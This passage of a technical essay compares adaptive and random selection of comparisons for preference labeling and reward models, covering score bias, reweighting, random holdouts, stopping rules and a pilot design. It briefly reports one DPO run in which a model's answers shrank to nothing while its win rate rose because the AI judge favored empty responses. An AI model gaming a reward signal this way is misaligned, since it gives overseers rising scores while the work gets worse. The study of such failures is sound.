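Hamilton and Tawn simulated 100 pieces of work with a true standard deviation of 2, each compared 20 times. They tried four standard corrections that pull extreme scores inward. All four worked well with random pairs, but with adaptive pairs only one, the α-adjustment, came close to the true spread. It gives every piece the same small total of imaginary wins and losses (0.3 of each when α = 0.3), spread evenly over all the other pieces. These imaginary results link the highest-scoring pieces to the lowest-scoring ones, which adaptive pairing rarely compares directly.

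The best value of α depends on how adaptive the design is. In the GCSE data, α = 0.5 reduced the adaptive standard deviation to 1.43, in line with the combined data, but shrank the random one too far, to 1.15. Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose a bootstrap, which measures the bias by simulating the whole assessment:

1. Estimate the scores from the real judgments.
2. Treat these scores as true and simulate new assessments (they used 40) with the same pairing rule. Keep the original pairs only for the first round, because those were random.
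3. Estimate the scores again from each simulated assessment.
4. Average the new estimates for each piece, and subtract the original estimate to get the bias. Then subtract the bias from the original estimate.

If an essay's original score is 3.0 and its average simulated score is 3.8, the bias is 0.8 and the corrected score is 2.2. In simulations, this method reduced the bias to nearly zero for every combination of pairing rule and correction. It could not be tried on the GCSE data because the details of the pairing algorithm were not available. An annotation team should therefore save the selection code, its settings and the reward model for every batch.

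### Questions near indifference in market research

Market researchers had a similar argument about conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature of a product is worth to a buyer. One popular adaptive version shows two products that seem about equally attractive, given the buyer's earlier answers, and asks how strongly the buyer prefers one. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) proved that, for a product with two features, choosing pairs this way exaggerates the value of both features, and exaggerates the less valuable one by a larger proportion.

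Suppose the features are really worth 20 and 10. The first question compares them directly, and the answer has an error of +15 or −15 with equal probability. The next question measures whichever feature now seems less valuable, and for simplicity we assume its answer has no error.

| Error in first answer | Apparent difference | Next question measures | Estimate for first feature | Estimate for second feature |
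|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | 25 | Second feature | 35 | 10 |
| −15 | −5 | First feature | 20 | 25 |
| Average | 10 | | 27.5 | 17.5 |

Both averages are 7.5 too high, which is 38% of the first feature's value and 75% of the second's. The next question always measures the feature that the error made look less valuable, and the whole error ends up in the estimate for the other feature. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most.

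In an experiment on laptop bags, 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed set. The adaptive estimates of the features' values were 42% larger on average. People would pay an estimated $28 for a handle based on the adaptive questions and $16 based on the fixed ones, so only the adaptive estimate would justify charging $20. The two groups may have had somewhat different tastes, and the bias in the adaptive estimates was much smaller in the researchers' simulations, at 11–18%.

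Hauser and Toubia suggest asking people to choose a product instead of rating how strongly they prefer one. Most annotation campaigns already ask for choices, so the bias Hauser and Toubia describe doesn't carry over directly, but the GCSE essays show that choices can produce a similar one.

### When a team can ignore how it selected comparisons

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, a reply to this work, argues that analysts can ignore the adaptive selection once they have the data. It relies on the likelihood principle, according to which everything the data reveal about the unknown values is in the likelihood function. Hamilton and Tawn's derivation shows why selection drops out of this function. The probability of all the judgments is

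(product of the choice probabilities) × (product of the probabilities of selecting each pair, given the earlier choices).

The software selects pairs using only the annotators' earlier choices, so given those choices, the probability of selecting a pair doesn't depend on the true scores. It therefore has no effect on which scores make the data most probable, and the same judgments lead to the same estimates whether the pairs were chosen adaptively or at random.

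Even so, the estimates can be biased, because adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of judgments more likely. The likelihood describes only what one dataset supports, so it doesn't account for this bias, which is an average over all the datasets that a design could produce. In a Bayesian analysis, the true scores of essays with an estimate of 2 will average 2, however the software chose the pairs, but only if the prior matches how the true scores vary. Hauser and Toubia found that pulling people's estimates toward a common average didn't remove the bias.

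For a reward model, ignoring the selection is reasonable under three conditions:

- The training data include every label that influenced the selection. A team that discards its first batch after using it to choose the second breaks this condition.
- The selection depends only on information that the model has. If annotators can skip pairs that they find hard, the labels that remain will come from pairs with clearer winners than the model expects.
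- The model's form is correct. If the model is too simple, for instance because it has one weight for length on all topics, its estimates depend on the mixture of comparisons that the rule selects.

No reward model fully meets the last condition, so a model trained on selected comparisons may not be the best one for the whole pool.

### What reweighting corrects

Suppose 80% of the comparisons in a pool are clear and 20% are close, and a reward model correctly predicts 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the close ones. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 88%. If a selection rule fills 80% of a batch with close comparisons, the model's accuracy on new labels from that batch will be 67%. The team might conclude that the model is poor, or that it got worse when selection began.

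Reweighting corrects this as it does for unbalanced topics. Each group's weight is its share of the pool divided by its share of the batch, so clear comparisons get 0.8/0.2 = 4 and close ones get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This brings the estimate back to 88% but increases its random error, since a few clear comparisons now carry most of the weight. In this example, 1,000 labels from the batch estimate the pool's average about as precisely as 308 labels on randomly chosen comparisons would.

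Reweighting cannot correct for comparisons that the rule would never select, so it requires the program to choose comparisons partly at random, with known probabilities. For example, the program can draw each comparison with probability proportional to its score instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

The same weights can correct the training loss. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to do this with few changes to existing selection methods, but finds that it doesn't always help. The bias from active selection can hurt simple models such as linear regression, but it can help neural networks generalize by regularizing them. This suggests a team should try reweighting if it fits only the final weights on frozen features, and be more cautious about it if it trains the whole network.

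Reweighting also can't make training labels a fair test of the model. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes the statistical bias caused by selection from overfitting bias, which arises because the model has already adapted to the labels used to evaluate it. The small amount of earlier work on selection bias had ignored overfitting bias. Selecting hard comparisons tends to make a model look worse and overfitting makes it look better, so accuracy measured on past batches could be too low or too high.

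### A random holdout

A random holdout avoids both biases, because the team draws it without regard to the model and never trains on it. In a campaign of 100,000 labels, one could work like this:

1. Before running any selection rule, draw prompts at random from those that users are expected to send, and two random responses to each from the current policy. Use one comparison per prompt, and remove near-copies of these prompts from the training pool.
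2. Mix the holdout comparisons into annotators' normal work, so that they get the same care as the rest. Keep the labels that contradict the model. Check pairs can't replace the holdout, because the team chose them for being predictable.
3. Choose the size from the precision required. The table assumes an accuracy of 70% and a price of $5 per label. Its last column applies to two models that predict different winners for 6% of the comparisons.

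| Comparisons | Cost | 95% margin for accuracy | 95% margin for a difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,500 | ±4.0 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | ±2.8 points | ±1.5 points |
| 2,000 | $10,000 | ±2.0 points | ±1.1 points |
| 4,000 | $20,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.8 points |

4. Add extra comparisons on rare, important topics. If 1% of prompts come from people in a crisis, a holdout of 4,000 will contain about 40 of them, for a margin of ±14 points on that topic. Four hundred would reduce it to ±4.5. Weight the topics by their share of use when calculating overall accuracy.
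5. Get a second annotator's label on some of the holdout comparisons to find out how predictable people are. If two annotators agree on a share A of them, no reward model can predict a single label more than (1 + √(2A − 1))/2 of the time. With 62.5% agreement, the limit is 75%, so a model with 72% accuracy is already close to it.
6. Check whether the rewards are stretched. When the model gives a response a 90% chance of winning, annotators should choose it about 90% of the time. If they choose it less often, fit a single number s so that σ(s × reward difference) matches the holdout labels. If the spread were three times too wide, as with the GCSE essays, s would be about one third. Leaving such an error uncorrected would make the policy move three times too far from the reference model for the same penalty.
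7. Keep another 1,000 random comparisons sealed until the end. A team that uses the same holdout to choose among many versions of the model will tend to pick one that was lucky on it.

We can estimate the difference between two models more precisely than the performance of either one, because comparisons on which they predict the same winner cancel out. The precision of this difference is more useful for deciding when to stop.

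### A stopping rule for a campaign

Before the campaign starts, the team should decide how much improvement would justify buying another delivery. A delivery of 16,700 labels costs about $83,000 at $5 each. Suppose the team wants accuracy to rise by at least one percentage point for that money. After every delivery, it retrains the model and calculates the gain on the same 4,000 holdout comparisons. It stops when the whole 95% interval for the gain is below one point.

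| Delivery | Holdout accuracy | Predictions that changed | Gain, with 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | | | Continue |
| 2 | 69.0% | 14% | 3.0 (1.8 to 4.2) | Continue |
| 3 | 70.4% | 9% | 1.4 (0.5 to 2.3) | Continue |
| 4 | 70.5% | 6% | 0.1 (−0.7 to 0.9) | Stop |

Stopping here saves two deliveries, worth about $167,000, if the contract allows it. With a holdout of only 2,000, the last interval would have been −1.0 to 1.2, and the team would have bought another delivery.

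This is a minimum expected gain rule that uses a measured gain instead of one the model predicts. It assumes that the next delivery will help no more than the last one did. That is usually true when the selection rule keeps working the same way, but not when it is stuck choosing pairs the model can't learn. If accuracy has stalled at 70.5% and the limit from repeated labels is 75%, the team should look for missing features or a faulty selection rule before concluding that more labels are useless. It should also check the average loss on the holdout, which can keep improving after the predicted winners have stopped changing.

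The holdout goes out of date when the policy changes, because accuracy on the old policy's responses may not hold for the new one's. After each policy update, the team should draw a few hundred new comparisons and report accuracy on them separately. A fall from 70% to 60% on 500 new comparisons would be more than four standard errors, which would be a good reason to resume labeling even if accuracy on the old holdout hasn't changed.

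## Testing adaptive selection against random selection

To find out whether a selection rule is worth using, a team has to compare it with random selection on the same budget. A rising holdout score shows that new labels are helping, but randomly chosen comparisons might have helped as much. Test makers have long made a similar comparison, although they usually compare adaptive tests with well-designed fixed tests, not with random questions.

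### How much adaptive tests save

*Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) compared a fixed 50-item pass/fail test with tests that can stop early. The table gives average lengths for the shortest early-stopping test. Both that test and the fixed test failed 5% of candidates at the top of the indifference zone.

| Candidate's ability above the cut score | Average items | Average items with exposure and content rules |
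|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.57 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.32 | 22.1 | 28.0 |

Without exposure and content rules, a candidate exactly at the cut score needed 32.4 items on average, a saving of 35%. The saving for a clearly able candidate was 75%. The rules added five or six items.

Such rules can cancel the saving. Yasuda and Hull (2024), in *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, simulated replacing a physics test that students take before and after a course with nine five-question adaptive tests, each using the results of the earlier ones. The short tests were about as efficient as giving the full test twice, but became less efficient when exposure control and content balancing were added.

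Adaptive selection also helps less when a good short fixed test exists. In *Computerized-adaptive testing versus short forms for pediatric inflammatory bowel disease*, four adaptive questions generally gave smaller standard errors than four fixed ones, but scores from all the versions were highly correlated (0.90 to 0.99). *Measuring psychological trauma after spinal cord injury* used a bank of only 19 questions. Scores from its adaptive versions and from a fixed set of eight questions all correlated highly with scores from the whole bank.

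The savings from adaptive selection also depend on the spread of ability. Suppose every item in a fixed test has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, while an adaptive test has items with the same discrimination at every difficulty. Perfect targeting would save nothing for someone with an ability of 0, 13% of the items at an ability of 0.5, 40% at 1 and 82% at 2.

In adaptive testing terms, a shared reward model is a single examinee, so an annotation campaign can't reduce the number of labels it needs by giving different people different questions. It can only skip comparisons that would add little information, and the number of those in a random sample depends on the pool of comparisons.

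### An active rule that did not beat random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Giyeong Oh and colleagues, compared adaptive and random selection during online DPO, using four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. At each of 625 steps, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, a selection rule chose pairs, an AI judge labeled them and the model trained on the labels. Both methods had the same labeling and training budget, and each ran with three random seeds. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three reward models, one deliberately weak, and three versions of GPT-5.

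The active rule first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model assigned low probability to its own responses on average. From these prompts, it chose the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO infers from the model.

This rule is very different from D-optimal selection because it favors pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently and ignores what earlier labels have measured. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against rules designed to collect informative labels.

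Random pairs led to a higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows five combinations. Win rates are against the model before DPO. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
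|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

The benchmarks matter because a model's win rate can rise even as the model breaks down. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%, evidently because the judge rated empty responses above the original answers.

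Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile models steadier, because Gemma-2B kept its accuracy on the harmlessness task under the active rule but often lost it with random pairs. The evidence is thin. With the Beaver judge, the average and standard deviation (15.9 points) for random pairs are about what we would see if only one of the three runs had lost 28 points. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with the active rule.

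Each cycle of labeling and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random pairs. The researchers tested only one active selection rule and no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Large differences in a varied pool

Selecting pairs with large differences in reward worked much better for Melikidze and colleagues, who drew responses from 30 models instead of one. The table compares several selection rules on UltraFeedback prompts, with one pair selected per prompt. Both scores are gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first is an average over four benchmarks after DPO, and the second measures a reward model trained on the same labels.

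| Rule | Pairs it favors | Gain after DPO | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain chance of winning | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that both seem good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that seems good and one that seems bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference | 0.120 | 0.339 |
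| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's response and a small one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 after DPO and below 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax matched random selection for training a reward model but did worse for DPO. A team that measured only one of these outcomes could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

DeltaQwen needs no labels, since it assumes the larger model's response is better. It had the highest score after DPO, so beating random pairs isn't enough to show that a rule is worth its labeling budget. But it was by far the worst rule for training a reward model, and it also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

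*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation for these results. In its experiments, better preferred responses consistently helped DPO, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. That alone would favor double Thompson sampling, which finds two good responses. But the paper also shows that DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the preferred than among the rejected, so it learns almost nothing when the two groups are nearly the same. DPO therefore needs good responses paired with noticeably different ones, and a pool from 30 models supplies many such pairs.

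Researchers can choose prompts on the same principle. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) score each prompt by sampling several responses to it. They use a reward model to predict the probability that one response beats the other in each pair, then average the squared distance of these probabilities from 50%. A prompt scores 0.01 if every predicted split is 60:40 and 0.16 if every split is 90:10. They prove that a low score limits how much a prompt can change the model in DPO.

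In experiments by Guo and colleagues, prompts with high scores beat random prompts, and the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts beat the full dataset. The researchers describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. Their method also needs an existing reward model, so a team starting from nothing would have to buy labels first.

### Savings that depend on the baseline

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated annotators with a larger reward model trained on human choices. The Gemma model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks predicted the winner of every pair. The system requested a label for the pair on which these predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a text, it chose a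 pair in which one response said "positive" and the other "neutral", rather than a pair that said "positive" in two different ways.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched offline training on 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. But the offline version took all its responses from the starting policy, so the measured reduction includes the benefit of updating the policy as labels arrive.

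The same study included a fairer baseline that updated the policy after every 64 labels, as the full system did, but chose a random pair from the 16 responses for labeling. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and active selection each bring large gains, but they quantify the saving only against offline training, so it is unclear how much of it comes from selection. The study is still the best evidence that selection can help while the policy is changing. Its selection rule favors pairs on which networks disagree, while the rule that Oh and colleagues tested favors pairs with a large inferred difference in reward.

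A weak baseline can also exaggerate savings in simulations. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) estimated a separate strength for each of 100 simulated responses. Their adaptive tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. They count this as a saving of about 86%.

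A rough calculation suggests that how the pairs were chosen can't explain most of this. With strengths as spread out as theirs, a random pair supplies about 0.17 units of information on average, and no pair can supply more than 0.25. Ignoring ties, which their simulation allows, even perfect selection should save only about 30% of the comparisons. The rest probably comes from how the two methods turned the results into scores.

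Using a better model can improve results more than selecting comparisons better. Zhou and Biyik ran active and random versions of five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 seeds and 60 labels after a small starting set. They scored each method by the normalized area under its learning curve. Active selection raised the score of the ensemble of networks by 0.12 but raised that of their own method by only 0.01, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With active selection, their method beat the ensemble by 0.05, so even with random comparisons it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with active selection.

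With two other selection rules, entropy and disagreement, the active versions of the two best methods no longer beat their random versions. Results can also change with the language model. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), the paper's own rule consistently did best, but a competing rule, APLP, did well on Gemma and worse than random selection on Llama-2. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so that experiment could not test whether people would have agreed.

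### From reward models to policies and people

Many of the positive results come from settings that make selection easier. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, D-optimal selection beat random selection with simulated annotators, frozen embeddings as inputs and a policy that did not change. A better reward model also may not lead to a better policy. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies with their reward models, the policies performed about equally well, even though some reward models predicted preferences much better than others.

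The researchers also repeated their reward-model experiments with labels from crowdworkers. No method predicted these labels well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They suspect that the workers had different preferences, a problem that usually doesn't arise with simulated annotators.

Adaptive selection sometimes keeps its advantage with real human labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* found an advantage for its greedy rule on recorded human comparisons. In a survey experiment on Facebook, Zhang and colleagues found that actively chosen questions predicted people's remaining answers better than random questions or an order designed by experts, though the improvement varied between questions. Because the survey measured individuals, it is stronger evidence for using adaptive selection with personalized reward models than with shared ones. For the GCSE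 essays, however, scores from human judgments of random pairs matched outside measures slightly better than scores from adaptive pairs.

None of these studies had people label chatbot answers in two parallel arms, one with actively selected pairs and one with random pairs. Recorded labels can't replace such a trial, because they don't show whether actively selected pairs take longer to read or tire annotators more.

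### The break-even saving

A selection rule has to save enough labels to pay for itself. Let c be the cost of a label, s the cost of selection per label, and f the share of labels saved. If random selection needs N labels, it costs Nc. Active selection needs N(1 − f) labels at c + s each, so it is cheaper when

(1 − f)(c + s) < c, which means f > s/(c + s).

If s is a tenth of c, the saving must exceed 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

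The twentyfold slowdown in Oh and colleagues' experiment added 172 seconds per cycle, which would cost about $0.19 on a processor that costs $4 an hour. Even if each cycle produced only one label, adaptive selection would recover that cost by saving 4% of the labels when human labels cost $5 each. With AI labels at one cent each, it would have to save 95%. The cost of computation is therefore a good reason not to select comparisons adaptively for an LLM judge, but a poor one when people do the labeling.

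Reading time can add more than s to the cost of each label. If selected pairs take annotators 20% longer and pay rises in proportion, each label costs an extra 0.2c. With s still at a tenth of c, the break-even saving rises to 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

Before the fixed cost of engineering, adaptive selection saves N[f(c + s) − s], where N is the number of labels random selection would need, c is the price per label, s is the added cost per label of selecting adaptively, and f is the fraction of labels saved. For 100,000 labels at $5 each, with s = $0.50 and f = 20%, the saving is $60,000, which a few months of an engineer's time could use up.

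### A pilot with a random arm

The following design suits a campaign of 100,000 labels. It uses 13,000 labels and costs $65,000, but most of that cost isn't extra, because the team can later train on all the labels outside the holdout.

1. Calculate the break-even saving, including fixed costs, and choose the main outcome before buying any labels.
2. Draw a random holdout of 4,000 comparisons for both arms to share. Collect another 1,000 random labels to train the starting model.
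3. Split the remaining candidate pool at random into four parts. Within each part, run both arms with a budget of 1,000 labels each, and retrain the active arm's model after every few hundred. This gives four independent runs per arm. Retraining on one set of labels with four seeds would measure only the randomness in training.
4. Use the same reward model, training settings and annotators in both arms. Mix the comparisons so that annotators can't tell which arm they come from, and record how long each one takes.
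5. Combine the random arm's labels to train models on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of them, in addition to the starting labels. If the active runs match the random arm's accuracy at 1,250 labels, the saving is 1 − 1,000/1,250, or 20%.
6. If the reward model will train a policy, train one from each run and have people compare the answers. Test the policies on standard benchmarks as well, in case one of them has broken down.

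A pilot of this size can detect only large savings. Suppose doubling the number of labels raises accuracy by three percentage points. At the same number of labels, active selection would then have the following advantage:

| True saving in labels | Advantage in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 1.0 points |
| 33% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 3.0 points |

If two models predict different winners on 10% of the holdout, the 95% margin for the difference in their accuracy is ±1.0 points with 4,000 comparisons, before allowing for variation between runs. Detecting an advantage of 0.4 points would take about 24,000 holdout comparisons and cost $120,000. A 9% saving on the whole campaign is only $45,000, so measuring a saving that small isn't worth the cost.

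If the whole interval for the saving is above the break-even point, the team can use the selection rule for the rest of the campaign. If the interval includes the break-even point, random selection is the better default, because it costs less to run and the pilot results give no clear reason to replace it.
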